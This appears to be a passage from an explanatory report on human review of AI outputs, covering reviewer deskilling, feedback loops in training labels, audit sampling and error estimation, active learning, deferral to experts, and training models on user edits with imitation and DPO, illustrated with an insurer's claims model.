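Someone who relies on a model every day might become worse at spotting its errors. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. A Polish study that Sánchez reviews covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the colonoscopies done before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of those done afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and was not randomized, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

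Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 routine colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
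| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the periods before and after they used AI. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian evidence is weaker for the inexperienced doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

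For the insurer, even a temporary loss would matter, since its reviewers use the model every day. If they gradually caught fewer errors, they would log fewer corrections, and the model would appear to have improved.

### Missed errors saved as confirmations

The insurer's software saves every claim that a reviewer leaves unchanged as "confirmed correct". On a typical day, it saves 1,696 claims this way, including 76 with errors that reviewers missed. If used as training data, 4.5% of these confirmations would be wrong overall, but the share is 12% among claims where the model had low confidence and can be far higher for particular kinds of claim.

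Suppose that in 100 of the 380 errors, the model refuses a claim for groundwater damage because it doesn't count rising groundwater as a flood, although the policy does. Few reviewers know that the policy covers this, so they catch only 40 of these errors. They catch 264 of the other 280, so the total is still 304.

| Errors | Number | Corrected | Saved as confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundwater claims | 100 | 40 | 60 |
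| Everything else | 280 | 264 | 16 |

In a training set built from these reviews, 60% of the groundwater claims that the model wrongly refused are labeled "refuse". A model trained on these labels will probably keep refusing such claims, even as it improves on other claims.

Testing with the same labels makes this harder to discover. The old model wrongly refuses all 100 groundwater claims and scores 60 out of 100, while a new version that correctly pays all of them scores 40. The labels also understate the old model's overall error rate on the reviewed claims, giving 15.2% when the actual rate is 19%.

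*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this arrangement an "ML model feedback loop", in which a system's decisions change the data used to train or test later versions. The loop doesn't arise if the labels enter the data independently of the system's decisions. The insurer could get such labels by having a specialist decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's answers. It could also record whether a reviewer had seen the model's answer before deciding, and save an unchanged claim as "not changed" instead of "correct".

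### Remedies and what they cost

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the model's answer reduces overreliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes. But reviewers then have to do the whole task instead of checking a finished decision. Suppose this doubles the cost of a review to €6 and raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 90%. In the middle-confidence band, the insurer's average gain of €1.80 per claim would become a loss of €0.60. In the low-confidence band, the gain would fall from €13 to €12. Under these assumptions, deciding first is too expensive for the insurer's daily work, but it is worth paying for on claims that will become test data, because the insurer uses those labels to choose which version of the model to release.

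A company can measure how many errors each reviewer catches by adding cases with known mistakes to the queue. Beck, Lee and colleagues used 30 of every 100 tweets in the students' work as checks with known answers. Fewer checks take less of the reviewers' time but give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, and those 50 reviews cost €150. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A company that planted only typing errors in the emissions task would have measured a catch rate of 82% and never learned that people missed most violations of the definitions. Planted cases must also stay out of live payments and training data.

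It is less clear that planted errors make people more careful. Three wrong figures at the start didn't change how participants in *Bias in the Loop* judged the rest, although nobody had told them the figures were wrong. Telling reviewers about each planted error they missed might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If another reviewer checked all 1,696 confirmed claims and caught 80% of the remaining errors, the number missed would fall from 76 to about 15. That would cost €5,088 a day and save about €3,040. Checking only the 340 confirmed claims from the low-confidence band would cost €1,020 and save €1,600. But if the second reviewer knows as little about groundwater as the first, checking all the confirmed claims would still leave about 37 errors.

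Two people who see the same suggestion don't judge independently. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five people agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions and with 38% when the form already highlighted them. A company that treated agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality would have preferred the highlighted form. The second reviewer should therefore not see the model's answer or the first reviewer's, though this again requires the effort of deciding from scratch.

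Breaks and rotation between tasks are cheap to introduce, and attention probably declines over time. Anthropic's coding testers, for example, blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But none of the experiments above tested whether breaks restore accuracy, and ten tables of emissions data were too few to show fatigue. A ten-minute break in every hour would raise the cost of a review from €3 to €3.60, or €1,200 a day for 2,000 claims. To pay for that, the insurer's reviewers would have to catch 24 more errors a day, raising their catch rate from 80% to about 86%. The insurer could give breaks to half its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each group catches. Rotating reviewers so that they decide some claims without the model might also preserve their skill, though the colonoscopy studies don't test that.

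Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest having some people flag errors and others fix them, so that flagging creates no extra work for the person who does it, but the second person also has to read the claim. Since the extra work didn't reduce overall accuracy in their experiment, dividing the tasks is probably worthwhile only where a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary change.

Showing reviewers where a model is uncertain can improve their corrections. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 120 people corrected boxes that a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Without help, they tended to adjust boxes that were already good and leave the uncertain ones alone. When the color of each edge showed how uncertain the model was about its position, they worked more on the uncertain boxes. The study measured quality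 as the area where the drawn box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. This rose from 86.9% for the model alone to 88.3% with ordinary review and 89.0% with the colors. People were also about 7% faster with the colors, though this gain was less certain than the gain in quality.

The same colors made people less likely to adjust boxes with high model confidence. That saves time when the confidence is justified, but it would make confident errors, like the groundwater refusals, even harder to catch. For those refusals, the insurer would do better to show the policy's definition of "flood" next to the model's decision, so a reviewer can check the decision in a few seconds.

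## Using reviewed cases as training data

Suppose a reviewer notices that the model wrongly refused a groundwater claim and changes the refusal to a payment of €900. That correction can improve the next version of the model only if it completes the feedback path. The table follows one day's 304 corrections along that path, using invented losses.

| Step | What happens | How corrections drop out | Left |
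|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software saves the claim, the model's answer and the reviewer's answer | For 34, the saved claim includes documents that arrived after the model decided | 270 |
| Clean | Staff remove changes that weren't about the right answer | 20 were goodwill payments | 250 |
| Settle disagreements | A second person decides the same claims | Staff drop 10 that nobody can agree on | 240 |
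| Add to the training set | Staff keep a fifth for testing | 48 go into the test set | 192 |
| Retrain | A program trains a new version on old and new examples | None, but 192 examples may have little effect among 100,000 older ones | 192 |
| Test | Staff compare the new version with the old one | If the new version does worse on other claims, staff reject it | 192 or 0 |
| Release | The new version starts deciding claims | If the policy terms have changed since, some labels are out of date | 192 or fewer |

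Staff also need to add claims that the model decided correctly. A training set of only overturned refusals would teach the model to approve claims more readily, whether or not they are valid.

Disagreements are a common difficulty. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language software. Those who had used a model to help choose cases for labeling struggled most often with hard cases, and next most often with having several annotators.

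A majority vote is the usual way to settle a disagreement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used one to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who hadn't seen the votes then relabeled 120 of the comments. The expert agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those with a unanimous vote.

Voting works badly when most reviewers lack the same piece of knowledge. If three reviewers each have an 80% chance of being right and make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But the insurer's reviewers catch only 40% of the groundwater errors, and a majority vote of three would catch about 35%. A specialist should decide these claims with the policy at hand. Dropping them would remove some of the most useful training cases.

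*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Digital Inventory of Cultural Heritage & Traditional Knowledge* (2026) describes a design for a digital library of Indonesian culture. Reviewers check a sample of the software's decisions, such as whether an entry is new or a duplicate. Their labels are added to the store of decisions and become training data for the next version of the model that compares entries. Each published entry also enters the search index immediately, so the software can compare later entries with it before any retraining.

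### Letting the model choose what people label

The insurer's reviewers label claims that needed checking anyway. In active learning, the system asks people to label the cases whose labels should improve the model most. The most common method is uncertainty sampling:

1. People label a small starting set, and a program trains a model on it.
2. The model computes a probability for each possible answer to every unlabeled case.
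3. The software selects the cases with the highest uncertainty, perhaps 50 at a time.
4. People label those cases, which join the training set, and the program trains the model again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the money runs out or the model does well enough on a test set.

One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(y | x) × log₂ p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the model's probability for answer y to case x, and the sum runs over all possible answers. A claim with a 55% probability of "pay" has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and one with 95% has 0.29 bits, so the software would select the 55% claim first. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) describes a simpler measure, called least confidence, which looks only at the probability of the most likely answer. With two possible answers, both measures put cases in the same order.

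A newly added classification layer starts with random weights. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) calls this a cold start. Until the model has learned something about the task, its uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases would be most useful for training, so developers can choose the starting set at random.

Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on ambiguous cases. An alternative called BALD compares the predictions of several versions of a model:

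BALD(x) = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

Suppose every version gives an ambiguous burst-pipe claim a 50% probability of "pay". The BALD score is 1 − 1, or zero. For a battery-fire claim, half the versions give "pay" a 95% probability and the other half give it 5%. The average is again 50%, but each version's prediction is less uncertain, so the score is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bits. Labeling the battery-fire claim would show which versions were right, so BALD selects it first.

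### When active learning beats a random choice

Active learning helps most when people can label only a few cases. On a set of trivia questions, *ATGen* (2025) found that random selection needed labels for more than 12% of the data to match what active learning achieved with 4%. *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) found that the advantage shrank as the number of labels grew. In one setup, random selection needed 1,600 examples, fewer than any other method, to reach 90% of the performance of a model trained on all the data. A large random sample probably already covers most kinds of document.

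Random selection also does well on cases that have already been filtered. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to pick out about 26,000 comments on immigration, then compared four active learning methods with random selection, using up to 530 labels. None of the four was reliably better than random selection. Uncertainty sampling was slightly ahead most often, and when people supplied the labels, its average score was 0.658, against 0.647 for random selection.

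Cheap labels from a language model improved performance more than careful selection did. GPT-5.2 labeled the whole pool for $28, while 3,800 human labels cost $316. On three of the four base models that Hakimi and colleagues tested, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better than those trained on the human labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested ways of selecting answer pairs for preference training, in which a language model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Choosing pairs by uncertainty gave no consistent gain over random choice, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some failures with one small model, Gemma-2B. Some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy on general tests fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, but it hardly changed with selected pairs. Other models supplied all the judgments, and the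 models in training had at most seven billion weights, so the result may not hold for human judgments or much larger models.

*Hidden Cartographer* (2026) warns that, for language models, uncertainty may not show whether an example is useful for training. Some newer methods identify questions that the model can't answer reliably. *KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had a model answer each question several times and grouped the answers by meaning. If the answers fell into many groups, it treated the question as unknown to the model. It then trained a probe on the model's internal activations to recognize other unknown questions without repeated answers. On nine open models, training on these questions matched training on the full data at about half the cost of labeling and computing.

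In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on the 10% of problems the models failed most often. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on school mathematics.

| Model | Easiest 10% | Random 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

In this kind of training, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between right and wrong attempts. It soon solves easy problems every time, which leaves no difference to learn from. However, Pikus and colleagues measured difficulty by checking the attempts against known answers. A company that wants to save on labels doesn't have those answers yet, so it would have to estimate difficulty another way.

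The insurer's situation favors active learning more than Hakimi and colleagues' filtered pool did. The model would be wrong on about 80 of 200 low-confidence claims, compared with about 11 of 200 chosen at random.

### When the best case to label isn't the best one to check

A review is valuable as a check if it prevents a costly error in the current case, and as a training label if it improves decisions on later cases. The table compares these two values for some of the insurer's claims, assuming that a review costs €3 and catches 80% of errors.

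| Claim | Value of a check | Value as a training example |
|---|---|---|
| The 300th similar claim after a storm, with a 30% chance of an error costing €50 | High: it saves €12 on average | Low, because 299 similar labels already exist |
| A large claim of a familiar kind, with a 1% chance of an error costing €5,000 | High: it saves €40 on average | Low, because the model already handles this kind well |
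| The first claim of a new kind, with an estimated 5% chance of an error costing €50 | Low: it saves €2 on average | High, if many more are coming |
| A claim that the insurer closed last year | None, if the insurer can no longer change the payment | Possibly high |

An insurer that used one ranking for both purposes would therefore do one of the jobs badly. It could instead use the review threshold for daily checks and label a separate set of cases each week for training.

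Uncertainty sampling is especially unsuited to safety checks because it misses errors made with high confidence. Such errors can be more common when a language model supplies the training labels. Hakimi and colleagues found that 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90% in classifiers trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 39% in those trained on a language model's labels. A review queue for low-confidence outputs would therefore miss a larger share of the errors made by a classifier trained on a language model's labels, even if that classifier made fewer errors overall.

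### Errors that nobody reviews

If the insurer accepts an output without review, its log contains no evidence of whether the output was right. The insurer's labels are selective labels, because they exist only for cases that an earlier decision picked out. Its reviewed claims have a 19% error rate, compared with 5.4% overall, and include none of the 160 high-confidence errors.

Retraining on the reviewed claims can therefore leave those 160 errors in place, because nothing in the training set contradicts them. Adding the 8,000 unreviewed claims with the model's own answers as labels would be worse, since it would mark all 160 errors as correct. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies a medical version of this mistake, labeling untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women for heart disease too rarely, so a model trained on such labels may recommend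 testing women less often than men.

Reviewing more low-confidence claims doesn't solve the problem. A model trained only on reviewed claims learns P(right answer | claim, reviewed), but the insurer needs P(right answer | claim). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that the error rate measured on labeled cases can remain wrong for the whole population no matter how much data there is. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates what we can conclude from the known labels alone. Any number of the insurer's 8,000 unreviewed claims could be wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 380 to 8,380 errors.

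In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) tried to fill the gap with existing records from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania. The county learns whether a child later had to leave home only if a call worker sends the case for investigation. For calls that workers almost never sent for investigation, the researchers added the workers' decision to the training data as if it were the outcome. This made little difference on the real data, but on partly simulated data it corrected serious errors that tests on investigated calls alone had missed. The method assumes that experts are right when they consistently agree. The insurer can't use it for the 8,000 claims, because no expert looked at them.

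Chen and colleagues instead use differences between decision-makers. A strict judge may keep a defendant in jail whom a lenient judge would have released, so assigning defendants to judges at random reveals outcomes that one strict judge would have hidden. The insurer could create similar differences by randomly assigning claims to two teams, one reviewing everything below 92.5% confidence and the other everything below 97%. The second team's reviews would show how often claims between those scores are wrong, but claims above 97% would still have no labels.

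In some fields, nobody can recover the missing answer. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, an event such as the withdrawal of life support made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. Experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. Models that ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the others. Bringing the main model closer to the experts' estimates usually made it less accurate on known outcomes. The insurer has an easier problem, since someone can reopen a paid claim and work out the right answer.

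### Estimating hidden errors with an audit sample

Suppose the insurer picks 200 of the 8,000 unreviewed claims at random each day, and specialists decide them without seeing the model's answers. If the model is wrong on 2% of unreviewed claims, the specialists should find about 4 errors. Each unreviewed claim had a 1 in 40 chance of selection, so each selected claim represents 40, and the estimate for all unreviewed claims is 4 × 40, or 160 errors. Adding the 380 errors among the reviewed claims gives 540, the true total.

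One day's estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 40 × √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 79. Finding 2 errors in a day would give an estimate of 80, and finding 6 would give 240. After 20 days, the specialists will have found about 80 errors among 4,000 claims, and the standard error of the daily average falls to about 18. At €6 for each decision made from scratch, the audit costs €1,200 a day.

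The general formula, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is

estimated total errors = Σ eᵢ / πᵢ,

where the sum covers all reviewed cases, eᵢ is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right, and πᵢ is the chance that case i had of being reviewed. For the insurer, πᵢ is 1 for claims that always go to reviewers and 1/40 for audited ones. Developers can use the same weights in training by counting each audited claim 40 times as heavily. The training data then resemble the full mix of claims, including the confident errors.

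Cases in the same group don't need equal chances of being reviewed. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) used unequal chances to check an automatic scorer. For one model, people reviewed all 23 outputs that text matching had flagged or that had the highest overlap scores. They also reviewed 20 randomly chosen outputs from the other 61 and gave each a weight of 61/20, or 3.05. The insurer could likewise audit large claims more often than small ones.

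The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Every case has some chance of review. No weight can make up for a group that the audit never touches.
- The software knows each case's chance and records it. If staff pick claims that look interesting, nobody can calculate the weights.
- People finish the cases that the software selects. If specialists skip long claims, errors in long claims disappear from the estimate.
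- The specialists find the right answer.

Developers who didn't run a random audit sometimes estimate each case's chance of review from past decisions. Chang and Wiens explain that this can fail when people or software apply a sharp cut-off, because some cases then have almost no chance of review. A few of these cases receive very large weights, which makes the result unstable. Very small chances cause the same problem even in a planned audit. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) reduces it by dividing by the sum of the drawn weights instead of the known number of cases, which makes the estimate less variable but slightly biased.

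The weights also multiply the specialists' own mistakes. If they catch only 80% of errors, they will find 3.2 on average, and the estimate falls to 128. If they also call 1% of correct decisions wrong, they will report about two false errors a day, which adds 78 to the estimate and brings it to 206. The insurer can correct for both if it has measured them:

true error rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

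The specialists in this example report 2.58% of audited claims as wrong, so the true rate is (2.58 − 1) / (80 − 1), or 2%. The correction fails if the specialists catch a smaller share of errors in the audit than in the test that measured their catch rate.

Predictions can make an audit more precise. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a method that predicts every case's result and then corrects the total with the audited cases:

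estimated total = Σ mᵢ over all cases + Σ (eᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ over audited cases,

where mᵢ is the predicted chance of an error. Suppose the predictions for the 8,000 claims add up to 100 errors, and those for the 200 audited claims add up to 2.5. If the specialists find 4, the correction is 1.5 × 40, or 60, and the estimate is again 160. Poor predictions don't bias the result, because the audit corrects them, while good ones reduce its standard error. The paper recommends such audits as the default whenever there is money for human labels, and treats a panel of judge models as an additional check.

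An audit can greatly change a result. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), an AI pipeline extracted information from 19,405 research papers, and a reviewer who couldn't see its answers checked 1,000 of the papers. Based on this audit, the paper applied a deliberately conservative correction, multiplying one of the pipeline's main counts by 0.415 and so cutting it by more than half.

Staff can also use the errors from an audit to find others. If three of the four errors on Monday involve groundwater, the insurer can search all unreviewed claims for that word and review the matches. These targeted reviews may supply far more useful training examples than the audit alone, but they need their own weights, because otherwise groundwater errors would seem much more common than they are.

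### Keeping test cases apart

A model can do well on a case just because that case was in its training data, so developers need test cases that they never use for training. Before training, they should randomly assign cases to the training set or the test set, keeping related cases in the same set. If one claim for a burst pipe goes into the training set and a neighbor's claim for the same leak goes into the test set, the test becomes too easy.

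The test set also has to represent all the insurer's claims. If it includes only the kinds that reviewers see, a new version that makes fewer errors on those claims will score better even if it makes more errors on the others.

| Claims | Errors a day, old version | Errors a day, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 that reviewers see | 380 | 300 |
| 8,000 that go out unreviewed | 160 | 260 |
| All | 540 | 560 |

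If the insurer tested only on reviewed claims, it would see the error rate fall from 19% to 15% and release a version that makes more errors overall. If it reserves half of each month's 4,000 audited claims for testing, it should find about 40 errors from the old version and 65 from the new one on those 2,000 claims. It can use the other half for training.

Cases chosen by active learning are unusually difficult by design, which is a weakness when they are used as a test set. Hakimi and colleagues held back from training 1,200 comments labeled by several people and used them to tune and compare all their classifiers.

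A test set also becomes less reliable as staff reuse it to compare versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 5% and make unrelated errors. On 1,000 test cases, the version that scores best will typically appear more than a percentage point better than it is, so it will probably do worse after release than its score suggested. Staff can check that version once on fresh audited claims before they release it.

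### Systems that learn while deferring to people

Some systems defer cases to experts, whose answers both settle the cases and become training data. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies an early version in which the same fallible people handle the difficult cases and provide all the labels. For example, a company might have employees screen every job applicant at first, then gradually let a classifier take over.

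The classifier can learn the majority's bias. Suppose 75% of the experts judge group A perfectly but guess on group B, and the other 25% do the reverse. If the system picks an expert at random, the answers are right 87.5% of the time for group A and 62.5% for group B. Keswani and colleagues prove that the gap doesn't shrink if the system then trains on the experts' combined answers, because this training rewards experts who agree with the majority.

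Their remedy is to use what is already known about who is good at what, such as which moderators know a dialect, to assign the early cases. In a test on 25,000 Twitter posts with 40 simulated experts, randomly chosen committees reached 79% accuracy, and naming two suitable experts for each of two dialects raised this to 82% or 83%. Simulated experts' mistakes, however, follow a much more regular pattern than real people's. The insurer could similarly send its first groundwater claims to the few reviewers who know the rule.

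Later research also accounts for the delay before an expert answers. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) model a platform that learns to classify posts but gets labels only for the posts it sends to moderators. Sending more posts produces more labels but lengthens the queue, so each label takes longer to arrive.

Saketos and colleagues keep the language model's weights fixed and learn only how accurate it is at each confidence level. Their cautious estimate is the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

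N × KL(observed accuracy, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where N is the number of expert reviews at that level, T is the planned number of queries, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With T at 100,000, as in their main experiments, three right answers out of three give an estimate of only 1%. A hundred out of a hundred give 87%. At the insurer's cut-off of 92.5%, the system would keep sending claims at that level to experts until about 180 in a row had been right, if the queue were empty.

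This caution is useful when confidence scores are misleading. On medical exam questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. A policy of trusting such scores had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the learning method.

The method assumes that accuracy at each level stays the same. Once it classifies a level as reliable, it sends few or no cases from that level to experts, so it could miss a later decline, for example after a change in the policy terms. An ongoing audit of a small random sample would still catch it.

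## Learning from edits and written corrections

When the insurer's model can only pay or refuse a claim, correcting its decision means choosing the other option. Written text can be wrong in many more ways. Suppose a language model drafts a letter to a customer with a flooded cellar: "Rising groundwater damaged your cellar on 3 March. Your policy does not cover groundwater, so we cannot pay your claim. You can appeal within 30 days." The policy does cover groundwater. An employee could correct the letter in more or less detail.

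| Correction | What a learner can extract | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | The letter contains an error | Which statement is wrong, and what is right |
| "The part about cover is wrong." | Where the error is | Whether the policy covers all of the damage or only some |
| "It should say that the policy covers rising groundwater as a flood." | The right fact, which also applies to other customers with this policy | How the rest of the letter should change |
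| "Dear Ms Berg, your policy treats rising groundwater as a flood, so we will pay you €900 on Friday." | A complete letter to copy | Which changes fixed errors, which were taste, and how the employee knew about Friday |

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much feedback at each level of detail helps a model revise an answer. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Another model inserted a small error in each answer, such as a reversed condition or a missing step, and wrote short complaints like those a hurried user might type. A large and a small model then tried to improve the answers.

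| Feedback | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. The large model gained less because it found most of the errors without help. In this test, the models only revised existing answers and were not retrained.

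### Imitating the edited text

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can use a single edit to train the model to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing.

Imitation is ordinary fine-tuning with the edited text as the label. For a request x and an edited text y′, training raises log π(y′ | x), the log probability that the model writes y′ in response to x. The model learns to copy everything in the edited letter, including the payment on Friday. The employee looked that date up in a payment calendar that the model has never seen. After enough such examples, the model may start including made-up payment dates in its letters.

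This problem is common in medicine, where software listens to a patient's visit and drafts a note for the doctor to edit. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 visits and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input didn't support. For instance, the doctor might have added a recent lab result, an edit that can be correct but still a bad training example.

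One study tested the effect of fine-tuning models on edited drafts of hospital discharge summaries. Real edits of this kind aren't public, so a language model edited the drafts to match summaries that doctors had written for the same patients. After fine-tuning on these edits, three small models wrote summaries that covered more of what the doctors had included. But their accuracy, scored from 1 to 5 by how well the patient's earlier notes supported the summary, fell from 3.39 to 1.94, from 2.92 to 1.95 and from 2.32 to 2.14.

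Jeong and colleagues then divided each edit into the smallest changes that had a single purpose, reversed the changes that the notes didn't support, and trained models on what was left. These models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported in eight cases than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine. Ten cases is a small sample, and simulated edits may differ from those of a busy doctor.

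The insurer could delete "on Friday" from its training letters in the same way. It could also give the model access to the payment calendar, which would make the employee's edit a good example to imitate.

### Preferring the edited text to the draft

Imitation ignores the draft, although the draft shows what the employee wanted to change. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses both texts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it as a simpler alternative to training a separate model to score answers and then training the language model to raise its score. For a draft y and an edited text y′, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

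loss = −log σ( β × log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] ).

- π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training began. The first ratio shows how much more likely the edited letter has become since then.
- The second ratio shows the same for the draft. Subtracting its logarithm rewards the model for making the edited letter more likely relative to the draft.
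- β controls how far the model may move away from the frozen copy. A larger β keeps it closer.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which the method treats as the probability that a person prefers the edited letter. The loss is large when this probability is small.

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the difference is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the edited letter four times as likely and the draft half as likely, the difference becomes 0.1 × (log 4 − log 0.5), or 0.21, and the loss falls to 0.59. Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round than to pairs it already ranks correctly.

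The loss depends only on the gap between the two texts. If the edited letter becomes half as likely and the draft one sixteenth as likely, the gap is the same as before and the loss is again 0.59. Training appears to have succeeded, but the model is now less likely to write the edited letter than it was before training. Some other text has become more likely instead, and the loss doesn't determine what that text is.

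*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-word answers. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. In one small model, the probability of "No" dropped from 85% to 1%. In a larger experiment, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that preferred and rejected answers both became less likely on average.

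The risk is greater when the model represents the two answers in similar ways. This is a concern for edits because a draft and its corrected version share most of their words, but shared words alone didn't predict the problem well. Razin and colleagues had to compare the model's internal representations of the two answers. Removing the pairs whose answers were most similar by that measure prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding an imitation term to the loss.

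Similar pairs can also be useful. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a method that creates them by having a stronger model improve an answer with as few changes as possible. If only the sentence about groundwater differs, the pair doesn't also teach the model to prefer a new greeting. An insurer that trains on such pairs should check afterwards whether the model has become more likely to produce the corrected letters, since the loss can fall even if it hasn't.

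### Treating the size of an edit as a cost

The third approach measures the edit rate, which is the number of words someone inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the draft. A developer can train a model to predict the edit rate from a request and a draft, then train the language model to write drafts with a low predicted rate. Misra and colleagues analyze a cautious version that assumes the highest edit rate consistent with the logged edits, because the predictions may be wrong for drafts unlike any that people have edited.

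The size of an edit measures the work involved, which may have little to do with how serious the error was. Changing a payout from €400 to €900 replaces one word in a 40-word letter, an edit size of 0.025. Replacing a ten-word greeting in the same letter scores 0.25, ten times as much. A draft that nobody edits scores 0, even if nobody read it. The insurer could give changes to amounts and decisions more weight, but it would then have to decide how much weight each kind of change should get.

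### Combining the three approaches

Misra and colleagues prove when each approach should work well. They assume that people tend to edit towards an ideal text, and that whatever the draft says, an editor has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal version. It follows that

distance from edited texts to ideal ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from drafts to ideal.

The distance here measures how much two sources differ in the probabilities they give to the same texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the drafts are 0.5 away from the ideal, the edited texts are at most 0.1 away when γ is 0.8 and at most 0.45 away when γ is 0.1. A model that imitates the edits will be as far from the ideal as they are, and more edits of the same quality won't change that.

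Preference training can avoid this limit, because an edit that improves only part of a draft still shows which version is better. But it needs a log that covers the kinds of text the trained model might write. Learning from cost works best if the cost follows a simple rule and the original model already writes good drafts reasonably often.

They then tested imitation, preference training and two combinations on summaries and emails. A language model played the users and edited drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". Strong users applied all the preferences that went with a text, while weak users applied only some. After training on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, each model wrote 200 new texts for a strong user. The table shows the average edit size relative to draft length, so lower is better.

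| Training | Summaries, strong users' edits | Summaries, weak users' edits | Emails, strong users' edits | Emails, weak users' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

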